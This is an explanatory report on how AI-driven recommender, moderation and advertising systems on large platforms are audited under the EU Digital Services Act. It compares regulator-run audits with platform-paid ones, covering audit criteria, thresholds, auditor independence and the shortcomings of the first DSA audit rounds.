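# Regulator-Run Audits of AI Systems on Large Online Platforms

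## The AI systems platforms run, and the duties they carry

Social networks, video sites, online marketplaces and search engines use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what each person sees, which posts to take down and which advertisements to show. In a regulator-run audit, a public authority tests one of these systems. The authority sets the scope, chooses the method and decides the findings, using its own staff or experts who answer to it. It might test whether the software that removes hate speech from a video platform wrongly deletes lawful posts more often in Bulgarian than in English.

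Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. Suppose a platform reports an error rate of 4% in Bulgarian and 2% in English. The software may be worse at classifying Bulgarian posts, the Bulgarian sample may have held more borderline posts, or the company's Bulgarian reviewers may have been quicker to call a removal wrong. The published rates would not show which explanation is right, so a regulator would need the sampled posts, the verdict on each one and the rules the reviewers followed.

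### How the systems work

Much of the argument about platforms concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that by the 2010s the largest catalogues held hundreds of millions of items, more than a single ranking model can score each time somebody opens an app. Recommender systems therefore usually work in two stages. The first gathers a manageable set of candidates, and the second ranks them.

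X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in detail. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the version the company released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software collects about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests and past interactions supply the rest. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each post, and these predictions are used to rank the posts. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged as unsafe by another system. The last step mixes in advertisements and other material.

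The predictions turn into an order by way of a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + (weight of a like × probability of a like) + …

The sum covers all the reactions that X predicts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that these also include reposts, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback. The model estimates the probability of each reaction, and the company sets the weights. Bekavac and Mayer report that in weights that became public in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

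Such a cut can reverse the order in which two posts rank. Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 both before and after the cut. One hypothetical post has a 4% chance of drawing a reply from a given user and a 10% chance of drawing a like, while a second has a 1% chance of a reply and a 50% chance of a like. With the old reply weight, the first post scores 0.59 and the second 0.39, so the post more likely to draw a reply ranks higher. With the new weight, the scores are 0.25 and 0.30, so the second post ranks higher, even though neither the user's behavior nor the model's predictions have changed.

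The choice of what to predict matters as much. Around 2011–2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by clicks to ranking them by watch time. Gamba and colleagues give two explanations, which may both be true: ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and longer viewing sold more advertising. This is a problem for auditors because a recommender can do exactly what its engineers intended, and so look reliable, while optimizing for a goal its users would not have chosen.

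A moderation classifier is a model that predicts whether a piece of content breaks a rule. It produces a score, and the platform decides what happens at each level. For example, the software might remove a post at once if it scores above 0.95, pass it to a human reviewer or show it to fewer people if it scores between 0.7 and 0.95, and do nothing if it scores below 0.7. If the platform lowers the threshold for removal, it will catch more hate speech but also delete more lawful posts. The choice of threshold is therefore partly a policy decision, and two companies with the same model could treat the same post differently.

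According to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, a platform must explain why it removed a post, and the user can appeal to the platform or to an out-of-court dispute body. Appeals also provide evidence of mistakes, but this evidence is skewed because many people never appeal, and people whose posts the software has shown to fewer readers without telling them may not know there is anything to appeal.

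Platforms choose which advertisement to show by combining an auction with a prediction. Advertisers place automated bids for each slot on a user's screen, and platforms commonly multiply each bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond. A bid of €2 per click with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents to the platform, so it loses to a bid of 50 cents with a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents. The audience therefore depends on the platform's predictions as well as the advertiser's targeting. An employer may aim a vacancy at every adult in a city and still reach mostly men, if mostly men clicked on similar advertisements in the past. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public repository of advertisements that lists the advertiser's name, the main targeting parameters and the number of people reached, but the repository does not have to include bids or predicted responses.

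Search engines also gather and rank, but they start from a query the user types. The engine keeps an index of the web, retrieves the pages that match the query and orders them by estimated relevance. Some engines, including Google with its AI Overviews, now place a machine-written summary above the links. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether AI Overviews draw clicks away from news sites.

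Chatbots compose answers instead of choosing among existing items. A large language model, trained on large amounts of text, generates the reply piece by piece, sometimes using web search results. Asking the same question twice can produce different answers, so a single test gives little information about how often the chatbot gets something wrong.

Chatbots can come under the DSA in two ways. First, a company may build one into a service the law already covers. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites the European Commission's view that a large AI model could fall under the DSA this way. X's chatbot Grok is the obvious example, and the Commission has opened a formal investigation into the risks of its deployment in the EU. Second, the Commission may designate a chatbot in its own right, as it has now done with ChatGPT.

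These kinds of system are becoming less distinct. Bekavac and Mayer found that the model behind Grok also labels posts on X, helps to moderate them and feeds into their ranking. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is working on merging language models with its advertising system and the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. An error in one shared model could then affect feeds, content removals and advertisements at the same time.

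### Why outsiders cannot see how they work

Personalisation is the first obstacle to outside scrutiny, because one person's screenshots are evidence about only one account. Unlike a newspaper, which has the same front page for every reader, a large platform shows each user different content, based on a history that only the platform holds in full.

The systems also keep changing. X's 2025 update added 65,319 lines of code in a single batch. In January 2026 the company released its recommender again, with a new prediction model. xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, presents that model as related to Grok. The new reply weight followed in August. Bekavac and Mayer's careful study, published in November 2026, examines the 2025 code, which X had by then partly replaced. Much research on platforms is similarly out of date by the time it is published.

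Platforms also test changes by giving randomly chosen groups of users slightly different versions of the software. Ten simultaneous experiments with two versions each allow 1,024 combinations. If an auditor sets up two accounts that differ only in the user's stated sex and they receive different feeds, sex may be the reason, or the accounts may have been placed in different experimental groups. The auditor can distinguish between these explanations only by repeating the test across many accounts.

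Published code is of limited use for understanding a live system. The 2025 release omitted experiment settings, model weights and many thresholds. The code lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but the live system may use a different number. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) takes some account of these difficulties. It requires auditors who use samples to allow, where appropriate, for personalisation and for changes to the service during the audited period.

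### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA applies to online platforms of nearly every size, but its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Very large search engines face almost the same rules. The Commission enforces these duties together with a national regulator in each member state, the Digital Services Coordinator. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that Zalando and Amazon both lost challenges to their designation in the EU's General Court and have appealed, and that the same court rejected a challenge from the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026.

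Once designated, a platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The Act groups these risks under four heads:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, among them free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

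The assessment must consider how the platform's recommender, moderation and advertising systems affect each risk, and account for regional and linguistic differences. The platform must then reduce the risks it has found, for instance by testing and adapting its algorithms.

The platform selects and pays an outside firm to audit its compliance with its obligations at least once a year. If the Commission finds an intentional or negligent breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

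Despite this detail, the DSA sets no maximum error rate for moderation classifiers and no fairness test for feeds. It requires mitigation that is "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and someone has to decide what that means in particular cases, such as moderating Bulgarian hate speech.

### The designations of August 2026

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* puts the number of designated services at 28. Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, where users build games for one another, qualify because they let people spread material to the public. ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt, which makes it what the Commission calls a "hybrid service".

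The companies supplied the user numbers. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) lists 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method used to calculate them. Roblox is only 1.6 million users above the 45 million threshold, so the method could affect whether the strictest rules apply to it.

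It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the 159.1 million are users of the search function, and that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search. The decision does not appear to distinguish between search and chat. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would also have to assess. Even if that fails, they argue, the risk assessment should still cover how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources. Their second argument seems safer, since choosing sources is plainly part of searching, but it would leave open who examines answers that ChatGPT gives from its training alone. The duties on advertising are clearer. OpenAI announced shortly before the designation that it would open ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, and it will have to include advertising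 in its risk assessment and keep a public repository of the advertisements.

The Commission says the new duties start in January 2027, four months after it notified the companies. The first audit period begins at the same time, and the auditor has at most a year to complete the report. The first audits of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox are therefore due around the start of 2028. Each company then has up to three months to publish its report, so the public may have to wait until spring 2028 for findings about software that was running in early 2027.

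The communications regulator Ofcom enforces the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023. Australia's regulator under its Online Safety Act 2021 is the eSafety Commissioner.

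## What makes an examination an audit

Lawmakers, consultancies, academics and campaign groups mean different things when they call an examination of an AI system an "audit". Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist quoted in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), describes AI audits as a way of understanding a system without access to its internals. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for examinations by people who do have formal access.

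For a regulator, a useful definition of an audit has five parts: an independent examiner, an audit criterion, evidence the examiner can check, a finding, and a report to someone who must act on it. The criterion is a stated requirement with a measure and a threshold, and the examiner compares the system with it. The definition does not require inside access because the need for it depends on the criterion. Test accounts may be enough to establish what a feed shows new users, but explaining why it shows them that content usually requires company records.

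Definitions of an audit differ in how much independence they require. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, accept a team inside the company if it is separate from the engineers who built the system. Lam and colleagues require an outsider who either has no contract with the company or, if paid by it, works under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The usual labels are also inconsistent. A firm that a platform hires for its yearly DSA audit is an "internal" auditor to Birhane and colleagues, an "external" one by the definitions in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), and a "second-party" one in the terms of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. It is clearer to ask who chose the examiner, who pays, and who decides the finding. Much of the literature on AI audits leaves these questions open. *A Chain Is Only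 as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor, although about two-thirds of them were only concepts or proposals.

The European Commission's 2024 rules for DSA audits count documents, databases, interviews and tests as evidence if the auditor judges them reliable. An accuracy figure is weak evidence unless the examiner can check the sampled posts and verdicts behind it. Under the same rules, the auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

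Diakopoulos (2026) stresses in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits only produce information, which other people have to understand and use. The DSA gives that job to the platform and its regulators. A company whose audit is not fully positive has one month to explain in writing what it will change, or why it will not follow the auditor's recommendations.

### How audits differ from similar work

A platform's risk assessment has an open-ended result rather than a pass or fail. An auditor can then examine whether the company did the assessment diligently, which is part of what DSA auditors do.

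A transparency report contains a company's own figures, often in categories the company has chosen. Wagner and Kuklis (2021) note in *Establishing Auditing Intermediaries to Verify Platform Data* that Germany fined Facebook €2 million for misreporting data under the Network Enforcement Act, a national law on illegal content that preceded the DSA. The figures in transparency reports are themselves audited under the Commission's rules, which require auditors to check that the information a platform has to publish is free of material errors and omissions.

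Academic research overlaps with auditing. Birhane and colleagues found 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 that met their definition of an audit study. They left out papers that examined fairness or safety in the abstract, with no link to holding anyone accountable. But their definition allows accountability to be an implied purpose, so a paper can qualify even if nobody has a duty to respond to it.

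The same gap affects tests by journalists and campaigners. The campaign group Global Witness examined how Facebook delivered job advertisements that did not target either sex. In France, Facebook showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and one for mechanics to women 6% of the time. No one had to act on this evidence until equality bodies in the Netherlands and France took it up. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that these bodies later ruled the delivery discriminatory.

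A regulatory investigation usually begins with a suspicion that a company has broken a particular rule and ends with a decision about liability. An audit requires no suspicion, recurs on a schedule and may well find no breach. Criminal investigations differ even more from audits, because prosecutors must prove an offence to a higher standard and suspects can generally refuse to incriminate themselves, whereas a platform under audit has to cooperate. The AI Now Institute prefers regulators' narrow inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithm, to broad audits in which nobody has settled which harms count. This is a good reason to write precise criteria, but a weaker reason to wait for a suspected breach, because outsiders may never see the evidence that would make them suspect it.

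### Two hard cases

Suppose a consultant confirms that a platform has a written policy on protecting children, signed by a director and reviewed within the past year. The consultant may be independent, the criterion is clear and the evidence is easy to check. If the platform's duty is to have such a policy, this is an audit. But the platform misleads people if it presents the result as evidence that children are safe, because the consultant checked only the policy document and did not test the software.

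Lam and colleagues nevertheless defend a more demanding kind of document review, in which the company tests its own system and the auditor judges the quality of the tests. They argue that an auditor who runs the tests may lack the critical distance to judge them. They work for a firm that sells audits, and they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. For a reliability or bias audit, a sensible compromise is to review the company's tests and repeat some of them on fresh data. The Commission's rules partly follow this approach, since they require auditors to test a platform's internal controls in every case, and to test compliance itself when they have reasonable doubts.

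In the other hard case, a regulator measures a harm that no rule forbids. Suppose it finds that 15-year-olds on a video app watch recommended videos for an average of 70 minutes after midnight on school nights. The regulator is independent and its data may be excellent, but no rule sets a limit to compare the 70 minutes with. The examination is therefore a study, not an audit, and the regulator should publish it as a study. It may also be the best basis for choosing a threshold later.

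The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks to minors' well-being, though it does not limit late-night viewing. A regulator that reads this duty broadly could derive a criterion for late-night viewing from it and audit the platform against that criterion the following year. Announcing the criterion after seeing the data would be unfair to the company and would let the regulator pick a limit that guarantees the result it wants.

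### Turning a vague duty into a criterion

"Mitigate risks to minors" is too broad to test at once, so the regulator first has to choose a risk, such as a hypothetical video platform recommending videos that promote extreme dieting.

The regulator next chooses which population to examine. A group such as "users aged 13 to 17 in the EU" is hard to identify because many children register as adults. Relying on registered ages would miss these children, while using the platform's own age estimates would introduce any errors in those estimates into the result. Under the Commission's guidance on auditing duties to minors, auditors should consider whether minors use the service, whether it has tools to establish users' ages, and whether those tools work.

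The regulator then needs a measure. It could ask trained reviewers to apply a written definition to a sample of recommended videos and calculate the share that promote extreme dieting. Suppose 10,000 teenagers each receive 1,000 recommendations in a month, and 8,000 of these 10 million recommendations promote extreme dieting. The share is 0.08%, so the platform would pass if the limit were 0.1%. But if 100 of the teenagers received all 8,000, they received an average of 80 each. If each of them received more than 20, the platform would fail a criterion that allowed at most 0.5% of teenagers to receive more than 20 of these videos a month, because 1% did. The second measure suits the duty better, since a recommender that learns from behavior can concentrate harmful videos on the users most drawn to them.

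The test period also matters, because dieting videos may be more common in January, and a platform that knows the test month in advance could adjust its software for that month alone. A three-month test with undisclosed sampling days would be harder to game. The finished criterion might read: "In each month from January to March, no more than 0.5% of users aged 13 to 17 in the EU receive over 20 recommended videos that promote extreme dieting, as judged by trained reviewers using the published definition."

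Even this test does not fully measure whether a platform has mitigated a risk. A platform with few dieting videos could pass without doing anything, while another could halve a serious problem and still fail. The Commission's rules therefore require auditors to compare how a platform dealt with a risk before and after it introduced its measures. A regulator could require a minimum reduction as well as setting a limit. It should also decide in advance how large an error in the evidence would change the finding, which the Commission's rules call the "materiality threshold".

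A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs in place of medical need, but health systems had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who only checked how accurately the algorithm predicted costs might have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. The same record would be useful for the audit's own measures.

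### Who sets the threshold

Legislators can write a numerical limit into law, so that every company faces the same limit and elected representatives answer for it. But a law takes years to amend, and a limit on dieting videos designed for today's feeds may make little sense for chatbots. The DSA contains no such limits.

A regulator can adjust a threshold more quickly and set different ones for different services. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal employment agencies generally treat it as evidence of discrimination when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. But officials then have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and platforms will challenge their authority to do so.

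If the platform sets the threshold, it can use its detailed knowledge of the system, but it also has an interest in choosing a limit it can meet. Current DSA audits lean towards this approach, since the Commission's rules have auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who finds a platform compliant by those benchmarks but has remarks about them should give a conclusion of "positive with comments". Auditors must still assess whether measures to reduce risks are reasonable, proportionate and effective, so a platform cannot escape its duties just by setting lenient benchmarks. Even so, a company that allowed 2% of teenagers to receive more than 20 dieting videos a month would have an easier benchmark to meet than one that allowed 0.5%.

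Standards bodies, in which technical experts negotiate common methods, are the remaining candidate. A current example is prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias that supports the EU's AI Act, a separate law on AI systems. It opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, companies that follow the draft must:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
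- choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk
- fix the error they will tolerate before they run the tests
- record these choices in a "bias profile", which forms part of the system's technical documentation

Fixing the tolerance beforehand stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but the company still chooses it. If two recruitment tools each wrongly rejected qualified women 6 percentage points more often than qualified men, the one with a tolerance of 8 points would pass and the one with a tolerance of 5 would fail. A related draft on risk management similarly requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to the summary in *AI Risk Management*, from the Greek standards body ELOT.

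The draft has other weaknesses as a model for public audits. It requires testing of a system's data and outputs but only recommends testing of its real-world effects. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not the public. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page on the project, the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" as they themselves specify it. Meta defended its delivery of job advertisements by saying that its algorithms seek out the people most interested, so a company might argue that a similar skew is intended.

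CEN and CENELEC (2025), the organisations responsible for the standard, have made a temporary exception that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes this route, objections to its treatment of tolerances may not change the first edition.

The standard is also of limited direct use for platforms because it supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. These rules may cover targeted job advertisements, but they do not cover ordinary feeds. A regulator could still follow the draft's sequence of groups, measure, tolerance and test, but set and publish its own tolerance.

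### Three ways to organise an audit

The choice of threshold is closely tied to who commissions and runs the audit. Under the DSA, platforms commission the audits. In a regulator-commissioned audit, the authority would hire an outside firm to do the testing and reach the verdict. In a regulator-run audit, the authority also controls the method and is accountable for the finding.

| | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who sets the criterion | Who decides the finding |
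|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-commissioned (DSA) | Platform | Platform | Audit firm, starting from the platform's benchmarks | Audit firm |
| Regulator-commissioned | Regulator | Regulator, possibly through a levy | Regulator | Audit firm |
| Regulator-run | Regulator | Regulator, possibly through a levy | Regulator | Regulator |

The case for regulator-run audits begins with the premise that payment influences an auditor's judgement. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to give its client the benefit of the doubt. The Tony Blair Institute's *Online Harms* (2020) acknowledges that financial auditors have to reconcile their clients' priorities, their own interests and their professional duties, but still recommends private auditors for platforms. The Commission's rules reduce this conflict of interest by restricting the other services an auditor may sell to the platform,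 but the platform still pays for the audit.

Cost is the main objection to regulator-run audits. The Tony Blair Institute says that having an inspectorate examine platforms itself is very resource-intensive for everyone involved. A levy could spare taxpayers, and the Commission already charges designated services an annual supervisory fee. But the regulator would still have to choose what to examine. With 30 specialists, it might test a few systems thoroughly each year, while DSA audits cover all of a platform's audited duties. Regulators also don't need to run audits themselves to remove the conflict of interest that arises when platforms choose and pay their auditors, because a regulator could choose and pay a private firm.

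The next premise, that only public authority can compel evidence, is too strong. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the companies they study. But the DSA audit rules give hired firms a right of access to data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, so a law can give private auditors access too. The regulator's advantage is that it can order a reluctant company to comply and penalise it for refusing, while a hired firm depends on its client's cooperation or a regulator's help.

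These powers can be slow to use. A company may dispute the scope of a request, claim that it would expose trade secrets, or go to court. If the dispute lasts a year, even good records may describe a model that the platform has since replaced. To limit the harm from delay, the regulator can test the system from the outside in the meantime and order the company early on to preserve its logs.

The last premise is that public bodies can acquire the necessary skills. In 2020, before the DSA existed, the Tony Blair Institute called it optimistic to expect a regulator to recruit enough technical staff, and warned that an under-resourced one would either act on poor evidence or avoid difficult decisions. Regulators still compete with some of the world's richest companies for the same engineers. Private auditors face this shortage too, and the Commission's rules let them subcontract for expertise.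 A regulator can do the same if it keeps enough specialists to judge the contractors' work. This premise is the least certain of the three, and it depends on whether regulators manage this in practice.

Even if all three premises hold, a regulator that writes the threshold, runs the test and imposes the fine may be reluctant to admit that its measure was poor, or may favor findings that justify its earlier decisions. Publishing the criterion in advance helps, as does assigning the test and the penalty to different teams. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns developers of the most advanced AI models, recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Platforms could also appeal to a court, though judges may be better at assessing fair procedure than sampling methods.

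The argument therefore supports regulator-run audits for some questions more than others. For a routine check with a settled method, such as whether published removal figures match a platform's logs, a private firm chosen by the regulator may do as well as the regulator itself. In the dieting example, reviewers must keep deciding what counts as promoting extreme dieting, and those decisions can change the result, so the case for having a public authority make and defend them is stronger.

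### Independent intermediaries

Wagner and Kuklis propose separating the checking of facts from the judgement of them. A public "auditing intermediary", preferably at European level and legally distinct from the regulators, would verify platforms' data on request. It would share the results only with authorities that have a legal right to use them, and only for a specified purpose. An election authority, for example, could ask how many political advertisements a platform had shown in its country and receive a verified answer without accessing the platform's systems.

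They offer several reasons for a central body. Fewer people would handle private data and have access to platforms' systems, which would reduce the risk of leaks. Regulators could not use an audit to look beyond their mandates. Platforms would not have to answer the same question many times, and could not give different authorities different answers. Small countries could use expertise they could not afford alone. Strict limits on auditors taking jobs at technology companies would also be easier to impose if they applied only to a small group.

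The intermediary would study how a platform produces its figures, then reproduce some of them and make spot checks, without needing to read everyone's posts. Wagner and Kuklis compare this work to audits of banks' controls against money laundering, in which auditors concentrate on procedures instead of examining every transaction. They recognise that such a body would become a target for political pressure, and want strong guarantees of independence and careful staff selection. They regard Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the Network Enforcement Act, as unsuitable because it takes instructions from a minister.

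The proposal was to create the intermediary through the DSA, but EU legislators chose audits by firms that platforms hire. An intermediary would still address part of the yardstick objection, since a regulator could not adjust the underlying data to suit its case. However, accurate data may not be enough to answer the question. An intermediary could confirm that a platform removed 40,000 Bulgarian posts for hate speech, but someone would still have to judge how many of those removals were mistakes.

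## Audits that platforms pay for

Under Article 37 of the DSA, a very large online platform must pay for a yearly audit. The audit covers the platform's duties under the law, from naming a contact point for authorities to assessing systemic risks, and any voluntary codes of conduct it has signed. The European Commission set out the procedure in its 2024 audit rules.

### From contract to published report

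Before it hires a firm, the platform must check that the firm is independent and knows how to examine algorithms. The two then sign a contract that sets out every duty the firm will audit, the dates, the people who may sign the report and a procedure for settling disputes. They must attach the contract to the audit report, and outsiders later learned of some surprising terms from these attached contracts.

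The platform next gives the auditor descriptions of its internal controls, its past measurements and its benchmarks. For each duty, the auditor uses these to estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The risk is higher if the service is prone to breaches, or if the platform's controls or the auditor might miss errors. The auditor would therefore need more evidence on the protection of minors for a video app popular with children than for a hotel-booking site.

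The auditor has to gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", which the Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The rules set no percentage. They also leave room for disagreement about testing. The recitals, which explain the rules, call for audits of algorithms to include tests, such as recalculating a platform's accuracy figures, scraping data from the live service or attacking the system to see how well it resists. The binding articles require less, leaving most tests of compliance itself to the auditor's judgement.

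The auditor combines the conclusions on individual duties into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes it negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 75 gets the same label as one that fails 40.

The auditor sets a timetable for any recommendations, and the platform replies in writing with an "audit implementation report". According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, platforms must publish the audit report and this reply every year, together with their risk assessments and the measures they have taken. They can redact sensitive information first.

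### Three rounds of reports

The first audit reports covered 19 services and came out in late 2024. Albert points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of those audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. X was the only large social network to choose a firm outside these three, FTI Consulting.

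The second round followed in November 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG sells these audits and has audited TikTok and AliExpress, so it has a commercial interest in the scheme's reputation. Its figures are still useful because they count published conclusions that anyone can check.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
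|---|---|---|
| Services in KPMG's comparison | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on telling people what happened to their reports of illegal content | 15% | 43% |
| Negative on recommender systems | 13–25%, depending on the duty | 0% |

Most of the negative conclusions in 2025 concerned moderation procedures. Platforms failed to tell people in time what they had decided about a reported post, or how to challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on the duty to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content, rose from zero to 23%. Far fewer conclusions dealt with how well the AI systems work. Some platforms had not published the accuracy of their automated moderation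 in each language, so they provide no error rate for Bulgarian, for example.

KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as steady improvement, and some of the fall probably does reflect improvement. But the three shares in each round add up to 100%, which suggests that KPMG left out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. An auditor might examine 100 duties and find that the platform breached 11 of them. If the Commission then starts investigating five of those breaches and the auditor reaches no conclusion on those five duties the following year, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even if the platform has fixed nothing.

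Comparisons between services also need care. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so one negative conclusion could count several times.

The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December 2026 that some of the year's documents had yet to appear, so it is too early for totals. It also found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, so auditors of that duty have a standard that the platform did not write.

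### What the auditors left out

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was investigating the companies on those points. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calls these gaps illegitimate. The DSA contains no exception for duties under investigation, and a need for secrecy would justify redacting a finding but not skipping the work. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.

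Holznagel's argument is stronger. Auditors always work with incomplete evidence, so the law requires reasonable assurance, not certainty. The Commission's rules also treat outside warning signs as a reason to test more, and an official investigation looks like a strong one. Albert suggests that the firms fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Their industry coalition, the European Contact Group, has issued guidance that auditors should in many cases withhold a conclusion while the Commission investigates. The Commission had not formally responded to this practice when Albert wrote, after the second round.

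Even where auditors did reach conclusions, they often had no real audit criterion. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law into the space for the criterion and added Meta's definition where Meta had defined a term. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook first blocks users at seven infringements in a year, for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook follows it, but will not ask whether four infringements should already count as frequent.

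The Commission's rules encourage this approach by requiring auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks auditors should borrow only the platform's metrics and interpret the law themselves. He cites FTI, which ran readability tests on X's terms of service and disclosed the benchmark it used. Without shared criteria, the same verdict can mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms popular with influencers. It found that auditors had judged all eight compliant with the duty to let users declare commercial content, although they understood the duty differently and examined it with varying rigor.

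Testing was also thin. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. If the confirmation failed 5% of the time, one submission would have a 95% chance of missing the problem. With 60 independent submissions, that chance would fall below 5%. There is precedent for such a test, as Holznagel notes that evaluators sent platforms batches of notices under Germany's earlier Network Enforcement Act.

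On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had followed a procedure. EY inspected the scores YouTube gave to the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had estimated any risk itself. Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports, found the same pattern. At least three auditors advised their clients to clarify when a new feature requires an extra risk assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one.

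Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the reports on the same 19 services to see whether audits make platforms' published figures more trustworthy. She found large discrepancies in how the companies met their reporting duties and concluded that a legal duty to publish does not by itself make the figures reliable. Financial auditors have developed common standards over decades, but platforms still use different formats and metrics, so their figures may not be comparable even when auditors have confirmed them.

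### What auditors tested on recommender systems

The DSA requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and, if they offer several ways of ranking, to let users choose between them. The largest platforms must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked such duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits.

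At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an influence. It did not measure how much, so a control that changed only one recommendation in a hundred could pass this test. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option of a feed without profiling existed and was easy to find. Holznagel notes that campaign groups had complained that users' choice of this feed did not persist, a problem EY did not mention.

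KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok, saying that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender systems and so could not tell whether the users' options had worked throughout the audited period. A legal right of access does little to help an auditor if the platform has not kept old versions of a model or a full record of the changes.

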